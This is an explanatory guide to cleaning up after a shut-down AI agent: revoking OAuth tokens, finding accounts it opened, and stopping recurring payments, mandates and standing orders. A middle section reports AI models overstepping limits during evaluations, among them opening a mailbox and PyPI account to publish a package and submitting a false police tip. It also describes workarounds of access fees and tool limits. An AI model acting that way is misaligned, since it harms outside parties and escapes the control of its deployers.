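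A success reply from the provider is weak evidence that a token was revoked, because RFC 7009 has providers return the same code for a token they have just cancelled and for one that was never valid. A script that accidentally cut the last character off every token would report success without revoking any of them. If the provider replies that its service is unavailable, the program has to assume the token still exists and try again.

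How soon an access token stops working depends on its design. Some tokens are reference numbers, which the mail service checks with the provider's authorisation server at each request, so cancelling one takes effect at the next check. Others are self-contained, and the mail service can accept them without contacting that server. If the platform obtained a self-contained token at 4:50 p.m. with a life of one hour, and the firm revoked the grant at 5 p.m., the platform might be able to send mail until 5:50. Even where providers support immediate cancellation, some of their servers may register the cancellation later than others.

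Several things can remain after a successful revocation:

| What remains | Example at the cookware firm | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Derived tokens | An access token that the platform obtained before the revocation | Its own cancellation or expiry |
| Cached decisions | A gateway that stored its earlier approval of the agent | An update to the gateway, or expiry of the stored approval |
| Accepted work | The limit order at the broker | Cancelling the order |
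| Separate registrations | The invoice-forwarding rule or the payment webhook | Deleting the rule or webhook |

RFC 7009 covers tokens and grants but has no procedure for the last two rows. Deleting a registration may require the token, so it may have to happen before the token is revoked.

### Revoking everything under one user's name

A deployer who doesn't know which programs hold tokens may prefer to cancel all of a user's tokens at once. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request for this. A company's sign-in system or security tool would send a service the user's identifier, such as an email address. The service would have to cancel all the user's refresh tokens and make the user sign in again before issuing new ones. It should also cancel access tokens, but it could report success without doing so.

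Requiring a new sign-in works well against an unattended program, because nobody is there to sign in. It also disconnects everything else the manager uses at that service, and the firm has to send a separate request to each service. Both problems are smaller if the agent has its own account, because the firm can then cancel that account's tokens without interrupting a person's work.

Parecki's proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Its latest version dates from February 2026 and expired in August. A deployer would need to ask each service whether it supports anything similar.

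Under the draft, a success code means only that the service has accepted the request and begun revoking. The service may, but need not, send a second notice once it has finished.

### A stored revocation that changes nothing

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when news of a revocation gets most of the way. They studied agents that reach their tools through gateways, programs that check each request and keep their own copies of the agent's permissions. They divided revocation into six stages:

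- C0: the issuer records the revocation.
- C1: the sender queues a notice.
- C2: a receiver acknowledges it.
- C3: the receiver stores it.
- C4: every gateway starts refusing requests.
- C5: no forbidden action takes effect during a stated period.

The experiment used eight gateways and two receivers, each of which passed notices to four of the gateways. The researchers revoked an agent's session, then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation notice. The researchers then replayed 225 tool calls. The four gateways cut off from their receiver allowed all 112 calls they received, and each call created a file or a database row. The other four refused all 113 of theirs. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions on each of two sets of machines. Once the researchers restored the link, every gateway refused the calls.

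The failure rate of just under half reflects how the researchers divided the calls between the receivers, so it is not an estimate of how often such links break in practice. The experiment does show that a sender can hold a valid acknowledgement from every receiver while half the gateways are still open.

Liu and colleagues also tested how a live agent reacted to the revocation, using one model on ten tasks with two attempts at each. When the gateways worked properly, they refused all 31 calls the agent made after the revocation. When the link was blocked, the agent made 344 further calls, all of which went through, and 145 of them changed something. It seems that an agent tends to give up when its calls are refused and otherwise carries on with its task.

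After revoking the workflow's grant, the cookware firm could run a harmless test step, such as reading one old message, and check that the mail provider rejects it. A rejected request is better evidence that access has ended than a receipt for the revocation. It covers only that service, though, and test requests alone can't prove that nothing can still act.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

The largest well-documented case of grants outliving their purpose involved stolen access tokens for Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites. Drift was owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Customers gave Drift access to other services, often Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. In August 2025, an intruder stole the tokens that provided this access and used them to read those records.

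| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder has access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, a code-hosting service |
| 8 to 18 August | The intruder uses stolen tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The intruder reads mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active tokens |
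| 23 August | The two companies notify Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of tokens for Drift's email connection |

The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google's investigators knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft may have affected. It later reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. The true number probably lies between the two, since the first figure includes all possible victims and the second only those that had confirmed it publicly.

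The revocation came two days after the last known theft from Salesforce. The intruder had spent days studying Cloudflare's support records and then copied them in just over three minutes on 17 August. Cloudflare learned of the problem three days after the revocation. It then disabled Drift's user account, withdrew the application's ID and secrets, and disconnected every other outside service from its Salesforce account.

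Salesloft and Salesforce could cut off all of Drift's tokens at once because they could see the application across all its customers. An individual customer had a harder job. Larsen, Lin and colleagues told customers in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) to list every connected service from Drift's settings page, then revoke the credentials and search the logs at each one. For Salesforce, the log search covered the Drift connection user's activity, the application's sign-ins and the queries it had run.

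The first revocation also missed the email tokens. Salesloft initially said that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Eight days after the Salesforce revocation, Google confirmed that the email tokens had been stolen, revoked them and disabled the connection. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

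Other credentials had to be revoked or replaced separately. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that Salesloft replaced the OAuth keys it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys (fixed credentials that a program presents directly) had to revoke those keys at each service. Cloudflare also found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen support records, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. Revoking Drift's grants did not disable those tokens, so Cloudflare replaced them all.

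Salesloft did not explain in its September statement how the intruder got into the GitHub account or moved from there to the cloud environment that held the tokens. It did disclose that the intruder added a guest user and set up workflows during the months they had access. Revoking Drift's tokens would not remove the guest user or the workflows.

### Grants to an abandoned AI product

A 2026 case is closer to the cookware firm's situation, because it began with a permission for AI agents. Context AI ran a consumer product whose agents could act in a user's other applications. Vercel, a web hosting company, was not a customer, but one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted what Context AI's *Security Update* (2026) calls "Allow All" permissions.

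In March, Context AI discovered an intruder in its cloud systems and shut down the environment running its consumer product. It didn't realise until April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably stolen users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Shutting down the product's servers could not revoke a grant because Google held it, just as killing an agent doesn't cancel subscriptions held by other services.

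According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and moved from there into Vercel's systems, where some customers had stored keys and passwords. Neither company says when the attacker first used the Google token, so it isn't clear whether faster revocation in March would have prevented the break-in. Vercel published the application's ID so that administrators elsewhere could search for the same grant, and it closed the incident in October. It also warned customers to replace their keys before deleting their projects, because deletion would not make stolen keys safe.

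An old credential led to a second theft in June 2026, at Klue, a market intelligence company. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* reports that the intruder got in with a long-dormant API credential made for an abandoned integration prototype, then changed Klue's code to collect customers' tokens for Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and other services. The credential could have been deleted without disrupting anything on the day the prototype project ended. More than a dozen organisations confirmed that they were affected, according to FINRA's *Klue OAuth Breach and Salesforce Data Exfiltration*. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Klue revoked the affected tokens and Salesforce disabled the connection.

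### What administrators can list

The service that gives access stores the grant, so a firm that wants to know which apps can read its mail should check with its mail provider. A supplier list isn't enough, because an app can have access without a contract. Context AI had a grant in Vercel's Google Workspace even though Vercel had no contract with it.

The table below compares long-standing features of five services. Vendors often move or rename the pages for these features, and some features depend on the plan, so an administrator should confirm the details before relying on them.

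| Service | Where to find grants | Scopes | Last use | What the list can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Third-party app list; each user's connected apps | Shown | In the OAuth log | Grants on personal Google accounts |
| Microsoft Entra | Enterprise applications, with user and administrator consent shown separately | Shown | In sign-in logs, for a limited time | Grants on personal Microsoft accounts |
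| Slack | Apps installed in the workspace | Shown | Often has to be inferred from the app's activity | Apps in other workspaces that staff use |
| GitHub | Apps installed in the organisation; approved OAuth apps, if the organisation restricts them | Shown for installed apps | Each member's own settings | Apps that members authorised on their own accounts |
| Salesforce | Usage page for connected apps | Depends on the app; the connected user's permissions also limit access | Shown for each user | Copies of data already in other services |

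Entra, Microsoft's identity service, also separates the permissions an application uses on a person's behalf from those it holds itself. An administrator who checks only the first kind could miss an agent that uses its own permissions to read every mailbox. Microsoft also sells Defender for Cloud Apps, which monitors connected applications. SC Media's *ShinyHunters group exploits OAuth trust, prompting Microsoft security upgrades* (2026) reports that in July Microsoft added faster detection of suspicious behaviour, analysis of each application's permissions, and a risk score.

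The date of last use helps an administrator decide what to look at first, but a grant that nobody has used for a year may still work. The Klue credential was dormant until the intruder found it. An old grant that nobody can explain is a good candidate for removal. If a grant has been used since the agent was shut down, something is still running.

Grants on personal accounts are the hardest to find. If the manager set the workflow to save suppliers' quotes to a personal Google Drive, the firm's administrators would not see that grant in any of their consoles. The platform's list of connections might show it, as Drift's settings page did for its customers. Otherwise, the firm has to ask the manager to open the personal account's list of connected apps and remove the entry.

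### One agent with two authorisers

Revocation gets harder when the agent also works for somebody else. Suppose the cookware firm shares a storeroom with a knife maker. Both firms authorise a stock agent that counts what is on the shelves, and the stock agent authorises a delivery agent that books couriers. The cookware firm alone authorises a price agent, which authorises a quotes agent on a copper supplier's system. The supplier runs the quotes agent, and the cookware firm runs the other three.

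The cookware firm now withdraws both of its authorisations. If it cancels everything downstream, the knife maker loses the stock and delivery agents, which it still needs and authorises. If the cookware firm cancels only what it can see on its own systems, the knife maker still loses those agents, and the supplier's quotes agent keeps its access.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for such cases: an agent should lose its authority only when it loses its last valid path to someone entitled to grant it. Let G be the network of authorisations, R the set withdrawn, and reach(G) everyone whom a chain of valid authorisations still connects to an original source. The agents to cut off are then

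T = reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)

where the backslash means "without". Before the withdrawal, all four agents are in reach(G). Afterwards, the stock and delivery agents remain because of the knife maker, so T contains only the price and quotes agents.

| Method | Agents cut off | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything downstream | Stock, delivery, price, quotes | Two agents stopped wrongly |
| Everything downstream on the firm's own systems | Stock, delivery, price | Two stopped wrongly, one left with access |
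| VERA's rule | Price, quotes | None |

If the knife maker withdraws its authorisation the same afternoon, the calculation has to include both withdrawals. If the system tests each one separately against the original network, each test will show that the stock agent still has another authoriser, and the agent will be left running with none.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 500 recorded runs from the agent framework LangGraph. It preserved the shared agent in all 320 cases where the agent still had another authoriser but cancelling everything downstream would have stopped it. The runs came from 25 combinations of workflow and input, each repeated 20 times, so they don't show how common shared agents are. The rule also depends on an accurate record of authorisations, and it doesn't deliver the revocation to the services that have to enforce it.

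The firm should apply the rule to each permission separately. The knife maker can keep the stock agent running, but it can't authorise the agent to read the cookware firm's mailbox. The cookware firm should therefore revoke its own mailbox grant but keep the agent's app registration, because deleting the registration could also cut off the knife maker's grants.

VERA's rule assumes that either party's approval is enough. If the two firms had agreed that courier payments need approval from both, the cookware firm's withdrawal should end that permission at once, even though the knife maker still approves. Only the firms know which arrangement they meant, so they should write it down when they first authorise the agent.

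## Accounts an agent opens on outside services

An OAuth grant gives an agent access to an existing account, but an agent can also open new ones, as the cookware firm's agent did at the price-data company. The firm can't close an account it doesn't know about, and it may struggle to close one it finds if only the agent had the login.

### Ordinary sign-up with an email address

An agent can open an account on most websites with little more than an email address. It fills in the form, follows the link in the confirmation message and sets a password. Some sites also ask for a phone number, which makes sign-up harder for an agent. Once the account is open, the service treats anyone who has the password, or who can reset it through the mailbox, as the customer.

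Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that got past this obstacle. Anthropic had told Claude Mythos 5 that its security test was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the access open. During the test, the model tried to publish a package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for a free phone number, then tried and failed to get money to pay for one. It finally found a free email provider that would accept it and used the new mailbox to open the PyPI account.

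The test's instructions didn't include opening either account. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic doesn't say what happened to the PyPI account or the mailbox. Removing a package doesn't necessarily close the account that published it, and the mailbox was at a different company.

Anthropic found this incident and two others in July 2026 by reviewing the transcripts of 141,006 test runs. Finding all three took only a day, but the earliest dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

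### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic then extended its review to other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), sorts the results into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a web-fetching tool. None of these involves opening an account, so the report is good evidence that models take unintended actions on real websites, but it doesn't show that they leave accounts there.

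The case that drew the most attention began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a false tip claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

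A submitted form can be harder to withdraw than an account is to close, because there is no login to use. On 28 September, Anthropic found a false tip that Claude had submitted through a website 72 days earlier. Nine days later it told the police, who had not known about the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

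Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company gives no count of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders can't work out how often this happens. The review is also unfinished. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works reliably.

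Most of these cases were discovered because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, which may also be the only record of the services an agent signed up for.

### The Cloudflare and Stripe protocol

In April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced a protocol, designed with Stripe, that lets agents open accounts without filling in a web form. It works through Stripe Projects, a command-line tool for adding outside services to a piece of software. Opening a Cloudflare account and buying a domain takes seven steps:

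1. A person signs in to Stripe and starts a project, which groups the services that one application uses.
2. The agent requests a catalogue of services in a format that programs can read, and chooses one. Cloudflare calls this discovery.
3. Stripe attests to the person's identity, which means that it confirms to Cloudflare who has signed in.
4. If the person's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one. If it already has one, the person goes through an ordinary OAuth consent screen.
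5. Cloudflare returns an API token. Stripe's tool stores it, and the agent can use it to make changes in the account.
6. When the agent orders a paid service, Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token, which Cloudflare can charge without seeing the card number.
7. Stripe limits what the agent can spend at each provider, by default to $100 a month.

The agent can then put a website online at the domain it has just bought.

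InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* lists four things that still need a person: signing in to Stripe, accepting terms of service, setting up billing and deciding whether to merge code. The first three can happen before the agent has chosen anything. Stripe recommends signing in, linking provider accounts and adding a payment method before starting the agent, so that browser windows don't interrupt it.

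Agents may also be able to accept terms without involving a person each time. Cloudflare says that people must accept its terms, but Stripe's tool has an option, `--accept-tos`, that accepts a provider's terms without a prompt. Stripe also instructs agents to use the catalogue instead of telling users to sign up by hand. A developer who asks for "a database" could therefore end up with an account at a company they have never dealt with.

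The default spending limit is $100 a month for each provider, so an agent that uses three providers can spend $300 a month. Stripe's catalogue has more than 60 providers, which puts the theoretical maximum at over $6,000 a month. Free accounts don't count towards the limit. Stripe also documents a command that changes the limit without a prompt, and agents use the same commands as people. A firm that relies on the limit should check whether its agent can raise it.

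A limit also doesn't prevent small, lasting mistakes. InfoQ quotes a commenter who noticed that in Cloudflare's demonstration video, the user asked for superseal.club and the agent bought superseal.cc.

### Listing and removing what the agent added

Accounts opened this way are easier to trace than accounts opened through web forms, because Stripe keeps a list. The commands in Stripe's reference, which Stripe warns may change, cover most of what a deployer needs to do:

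| Task | Command | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Find every project on the Stripe account | `stripe projects list` | Gives only names, IDs and creation dates |
| See a project's providers and resources | `stripe projects status` | Covers one project at a time |
| See charges | `stripe projects spend` | Groups them by provider, not by project |
| Replace a resource's keys | `stripe projects rotate` | Doesn't update copies on a production server |
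| Delete a resource | `stripe projects remove` | Can't be undone, and leaves saved credentials on the computer |
| Transfer a resource to another owner | None | Depends on the provider |
| Close the account at the provider | None | Somebody has to do it with the provider |

A resource here is one instance of a service, such as a single database. If the agent's computer is gone, an administrator can download each project into an empty folder with `stripe projects pull` and then check its status. The download writes the project's credentials to the administrator's computer, so the administrator should delete the folder afterwards, which does not remove anything at the providers.

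The provider accounts stay linked to the Stripe account even after every resource is deleted, and Stripe keeps each one authorised until somebody removes the link. An agent that can still use the Stripe sign-in could therefore create the same resources again, so the firm should end the agent's access to Stripe before deleting them.

Stripe Projects can also recreate a project's services from a shared link, which lists the services but doesn't include the credentials. The link never expires, and anyone who starts a project from it gets new copies of all those services in their own Stripe account. If the cookware agent had put such a link in its setup notes, a colleague following the notes next year would open the accounts again.

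A commenter quoted by InfoQ said that Fly.io, a hosting company, used to create accounts at Sentry, an error-tracking service, that users could reach only through Fly.io and could not transfer. The same commenter described painful migrations from databases that Vercel had set up at Neon and Upstash. This is one person's recollection of earlier products. But Stripe Projects has no transfer command, so it is worth testing, while the project is still in use, whether someone can sign in at each provider's own website without going through Stripe.

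Two projects may also depend on the same account or plan. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, which covers a private preview for other companies' platforms, says that one provider connection serves every project in an account. Some plans can also support resources in several projects. If the cookware firm cancelled a database plan because its purchasing agent had ordered it, its online shop might lose its database too.

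### Mailboxes that belong to an agent

An agent can also sign up for services using its own mailbox. Stripe's catalogue includes AgentMail, which supplies mailboxes for AI agents, so an agent could get a mailbox through the protocol and use it to open accounts at websites that don't support the protocol. Stripe's list would show the mailbox but none of those accounts.

While the mailbox exists, it gives the firm a single record of confirmation messages, receipts and security warnings. If the firm loses a password, it can also regain access to the account by having the service send a reset link to the mailbox.

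Deleting the mailbox usually removes that option. An administrator cleaning up the Stripe project with `stripe projects remove` might delete the mailbox first because it looks like just another small resource. Stripe offers no way to undo the deletion, and the firm could then lose access to a dozen accounts at other companies. Losing the agent's mailbox matters less for accounts opened through the protocol, because they are tied to the email address of the person who signed in to Stripe.

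At the cookware firm, the price-data account is in the agent's name. If the agent used its own mailbox and the firm deleted that mailbox on the Friday of the shutdown, the firm would see a monthly charge on its card but have no way to sign in. It would have to use the card details and payment dates to persuade the price-data company's support staff that it controls the account. The staff might reasonably hesitate, because the person asking isn't the customer in their records.

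A firm can keep control of password resets for an agent's accounts by giving the agent an email address at the firm's own domain, such as purchasing-agent@ followed by the company's name. If somebody deletes that mailbox, the mail administrator can recreate it and receive the reset messages. If the address is at an outside provider's domain, the firm should ask whether the provider ever gives old addresses to new customers, because a stranger who got the address could reset the agent's passwords.

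### Finding accounts nobody recorded

No single search will find every account, but several kinds of record can be compared:

| Where to look | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every mailbox the agent could read | Confirmation links, welcome messages, receipts | Messages that the agent or a mailbox rule deleted |
| Password managers, browsers and key files | Saved logins and API keys | Passwords the agent never saved |
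| Card statements and Stripe's spending list | Providers that have charged the firm | Free accounts |
| Domain registrars and domain settings | Domains the agent bought; hosting companies they point to | Sites that use the hosting company's own address |
| The agent's transcripts | Forms it filled in and sites it visited | Runs that nobody recorded |

The credentials that `stripe projects remove` leaves on the computer are a security risk, but they are also evidence of which services the agent used. The firm should copy the service names from the credential files before deleting them.

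One account often leads to another. In the PyPI case, someone who found the registry account and looked up its email address would also have found the mailbox. It therefore makes sense to repeat the search with each new email address, username or card number until nothing else turns up.

If the firm suspects an account exists but can't find a login, it can request a password reset from the service and check the agent's mailbox. Many services show the same reply on screen whether or not an account exists, to avoid helping intruders, but they normally send the reset email only if it does. This is another reason to keep the agent's email address open during the search.

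### Closing an account

Closing an account may leave several things behind. Suppose the cookware agent built a website where suppliers could submit quotes, hosted it at Cloudflare, kept the quotes in a database at Neon and bought a domain. The site holds a key to the database, and a program at a third company reads new quotes every night and emails the lowest one to the purchasing manager.

Closing the Cloudflare account should take the website down, but the nightly program can keep reading the database with its own copy of the key. Stripe Projects doesn't copy keys to production servers, so the agent would have put that copy there. Stripe's list therefore wouldn't show it. The firm needs to stop the program at the company that runs it. Replacing the database key should also cut off any copies the firm has missed, if Neon rejects the old key immediately.

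**Billing.** The firm pays for the three services separately, so closing one account doesn't cancel the others. Stripe says users pay providers directly at the providers' standard rates, although the charges go to a payment method on the Stripe account. A provider may bill for usage up to the closing date. The firm should cancel each paid plan and save the confirmation before closing the account, because it may not be able to see its invoices afterwards.

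**Published content.** The firm should delete the agent's posts, files and packages before it closes the account, because some forums and code-sharing sites keep posts up after the account closes, and then nobody can sign in to delete them. Other people may already have copied the content. By the time PyPI removed Claude's package, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

As with a webhook's domain, the firm should keep the email domain registered, in a registrar account it controls, until it has closed every account that uses an address there. Otherwise a new owner of the domain could receive password resets for those accounts.

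## Recurring payments and standing market orders

The price-data company will charge the cookware firm's card again next month, and the broker still has the agent's order for copper futures. Both companies can act without hearing from the agent again. To stop them, the firm has to know who starts each payment or trade.

### Standing orders, direct debits and stored cards

With a standing order, the payer's bank sends a fixed sum to a named account on set dates. With a direct debit or a stored card, the merchant requests each payment, so the amount can change and the schedule is kept in the merchant's billing system.

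| | Standing order | Direct debit | Stored card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the instruction | The payer's bank | The merchant; in the UK, the payer's bank also records the permission | The merchant or its payment processor |
| Who can list it | The payer, in online banking | The payer in the UK; a US payer may have only past debits to go on | The merchant; the payer usually has to work from card statements |
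| Who can stop it | The payer, through the bank | The merchant, or the payer through the bank | The merchant, or the card issuer if the payer asks for a block |

A stored card is the hardest of these to trace, because a subscription that renews yearly appears on only one monthly statement in twelve. The firm should read at least 13 months of statements.

Replacing the card may not stop the charges. Visa and Mastercard both run updating services that pass a customer's new card number and expiry date to merchants that stored the old ones. Other merchants store a substitute number, which the card network links to the customer's current card. These services exist so that people don't lose their insurance when a card expires, but they also keep forgotten subscriptions going. The firm can ask the card issuer to block the merchant, and some issuers let customers opt out of updating. It is easier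 to give the agent its own virtual card from the start. If the firm later closes that card without ordering a replacement, there are no new details to pass on.

Stopping the payment doesn't end the contract. Suppose the price data costs $90 a month on a twelve-month term that renewed in March, and the firm blocks the charges in May after making three payments. The data provider may still be owed the other nine, or $810, and it can send reminders or hire a debt collector. The firm also has to cancel the subscription, following the contract's terms and any cancellation law that applies.

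### Stopping payments under US and UK law

In the United States, section 1005.10(c) of Regulation E lets a consumer stop a preauthorised transfer by telling the bank at least three business days before the scheduled date. The notice can be oral or written, according to the text on eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. For a payment due on a Monday, the deadline is normally the previous Wednesday. The bank may ask for written confirmation of an oral order, in which case the order lapses after 14 days if the consumer doesn't provide it. Under official commentary from the CFPB (2016), the US consumer finance regulator, banks must keep honouring the order if the merchant resubmits the debit.

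Recurring debit-card charges count as preauthorised transfers too. In BankersOnline's *Reg E Stop Payment on Recurring Debit Card*, a bank employee said the bank could stop a charge only if it had appeared on the account before. The reply was that the bank must accept any stop-payment order that arrives in time. An agent's newest subscription could easily be one that hasn't charged the account yet.

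Regulation E probably won't help the cookware firm, because it covers accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. It also doesn't cover credit-card charges. For a business account, the firm has to rely on its agreement with the bank.

In the UK, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* let a payer stop a direct debit or standing order until the end of the business day before the agreed payment date. A payer can't revoke an individual card payment after giving the merchant consent to it, but the regulations let the payer withdraw consent to a whole series at any time. Later payments in the series then count as unauthorised, which generally entitles the payer to a refund from the bank.

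These UK rules protect consumers, charities and micro-enterprises (businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million). A larger business can agree with its bank that the rules on revocation and withdrawing consent don't apply, and it may have done so in the small print when it opened the account.

### Purchases with nobody present

Newer payment systems let an agent buy things after its user has gone. Google announced one of them, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The purchase works like this:

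1. The agent repeats the request, and the user approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved.
2. The trusted surface signs two open mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. Both contain the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them.
3. The user leaves. When the price falls, the agent fills a basket and the merchant signs its contents.
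4. The agent signs two closed mandates, which cover that exact purchase.
5. The user's wallet, or whichever company supplies the card details, checks the payment mandate against the user's conditions and releases a payment token. The merchant checks the other mandate and takes the money.

An open mandate does nothing until an agent uses it, so it resembles an OAuth grant more than a trigger. Switching off the firm's server stops the purchases if the shopping agent runs there, but an agent run by another company can still buy the shoes months later.

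The user can limit what an open mandate allows. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the limits can cover the price of each purchase, the payees, the dates, the number of purchases and the total budget. Suppose the cookware agent has a mandate to buy polishing compound once a month, up to 12 times, for at most $100 each time and $1,000 overall. If n purchases remain, each costing at most a, and the agent has spent s of a budget B, the most it can still spend is

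min(n × a, B − s)

After three purchases of $80, that comes to min(9 × $100, $1,000 − $240), or $760.

AP2 doesn't require any of these limits. It recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandate lasts one hour, but the expiry field is optional, so a mandate for purchases "on demand" with no count, budget or expiry could stay valid indefinitely. AP2 also defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but its own example is 100.50, so a developer could confuse cents with dollars and set a limit that is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

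AP2 has no standard procedure for withdrawing a mandate. The agent stores the mandate. The checks in AP2's *Agent Authorization* cover signatures and conditions, but they don't require a merchant or wallet to find out whether the user has changed their mind. The underlying credential format has a field where a developer could link to a list of withdrawn mandates, but this helps only if the merchant or wallet reads the list.

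AP2's *Implementation Considerations* recommends that the shopping agent give users a way to manage their active mandates. The list is then inside the agent, so a firm that deletes the agent before exporting the list may lose its only record of what the agent could still buy. The firm should export the mandates, then destroy every copy of the agent's private key so that nobody can use the open mandates. Destroying the key won't recall a closed mandate that the agent has already sent, and AP2 allows a closed mandate to set a later payment date. To stop that payment, the firm has to contact the wallet company or the merchant.

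### Stripe's shared payment tokens

Stripe has a clearer way to revoke permission. Its *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a shared payment token, which a shopping application gives to one seller so that the seller can charge a customer's card. The application sets a maximum amount and an expiry time, and it can revoke the token at any point. The seller then cannot create new payments with the token, and Stripe notifies both the seller and the application.

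The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a $10 spending limit and lasts 24 hours. Stripe also records when and why a token stopped working, for example because it expired or the issuer revoked it. A deployer can save that record as evidence that the token no longer works.

The token belongs to the Stripe account of the company that runs the shopping application. The cookware firm can revoke the tokens itself if it runs its own agent, but if it uses another company's shopping assistant, it has to ask that company to do so. Stripe's *Adds the Orchestrated Commerce Agreements API* (2026) also introduced calls for listing and ending the agreements under which two businesses exchange these tokens. A deployer can use the list to see which sellers to check. Revoking the outstanding tokens before ending the agreements is safest.

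Sellers can use these tokens for recurring bills as well as single purchases. A pre-release version of Stripe's code library includes an amount limit that resets at a regular interval. A seller could therefore charge up to $600 to a token with a $50 monthly limit and a one-year expiry. Orb's *Support for agentic commerce tokens* explains that sellers who use Orb's billing software can make a token the customer's default payment method.

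Revoking a token may not stop the bill, though. According to Lago's *Shared payment tokens*, Lago's billing software uses the token only if the customer has no other payment method saved in Stripe. If the price-data company used Lago and had the firm's card on file, it would charge the card. If the token were the only payment method and had expired, the payment would fail and Lago would start its usual process for chasing unpaid invoices.

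The bank that issued the card usually can't tell whether a purchase was within the agent's instructions. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange details of what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has asked for comments on a draft framework that would give all three access to those details. For now, a purchase made by a leftover automation looks much like a wanted one to the bank, so the firm can't count on a fraud check to catch it.

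### Good-til-cancelled orders

Like the mandate for the shoes, a limit order waits for a price, but it can be completed without an agent. A good-til-cancelled order stays open until it fills, someone cancels it or it reaches a time limit.

Either the broker or the exchange holds the order, depending on the market. The New York Stock Exchange stopped accepting good-til-cancelled orders in 2016, so brokers keep these orders on their own systems and resend them each trading day. CME, the exchange group where US copper futures trade, accepts good-til-cancelled orders and can hold them until the futures contract expires. In both cases, the customer cancels through the broker.

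Many brokers set their own limits. These are the published terms at four US brokers, which change from time to time:

| Broker | How long a good-til-cancelled order lasts |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | 180 calendar days |
| Charles Schwab | 180 calendar days |
| Robinhood | 90 days |
| Interactive Brokers | Until the end of the next calendar quarter, or until the customer has not logged in for 90 days |

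The login rule at Interactive Brokers would catch an account that everybody has abandoned, but not the cookware agent's order if a bookkeeper logs in every month to download statements.

Suppose the agent placed its copper order because a hotel chain wanted a large batch of pans:

| Date | Event | Copper price per pound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The agent orders four futures contracts of 2,500 pounds each, at $4.60 or less | $5.00 |
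| 10 April | The hotel chain cancels | $4.95 |
| 15 May | The firm shuts down the agent | $4.90 |
| 20 August | The order fills | $4.60 |
| 27 August | The bookkeeper notices | $4.25 |

The firm is now committed to buying 10,000 pounds of copper for $46,000, four months after the reason for the purchase disappeared. With copper at $4.25 a pound, the firm has lost 10,000 × ($4.60 − $4.25), or $3,500. Futures accounts settle gains and losses daily, so the broker may already have asked for more money. With a 180-day limit, the order would have expired on 29 August, nine days after it filled.

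The slowdown that made the hotel chain cancel could also have caused the order to fill. An order to buy below the market fills only if the price falls, and the price of copper often falls when businesses are buying less of it. Most brokers also offer good-til-date orders, which expire on a day the customer picks. The agent could have placed one that expired on the day the hotel's quote ran out.

### Disconnections and countdown timers

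When a customer's program disconnects, a mail provider or an ordinary broker does nothing, but some exchanges cancel the program's orders, a safeguard called cancel-on-disconnect. The exchange and the program send each other short messages at regular intervals. If the program's messages stop, the exchange assumes that nobody is controlling the orders and cancels them.

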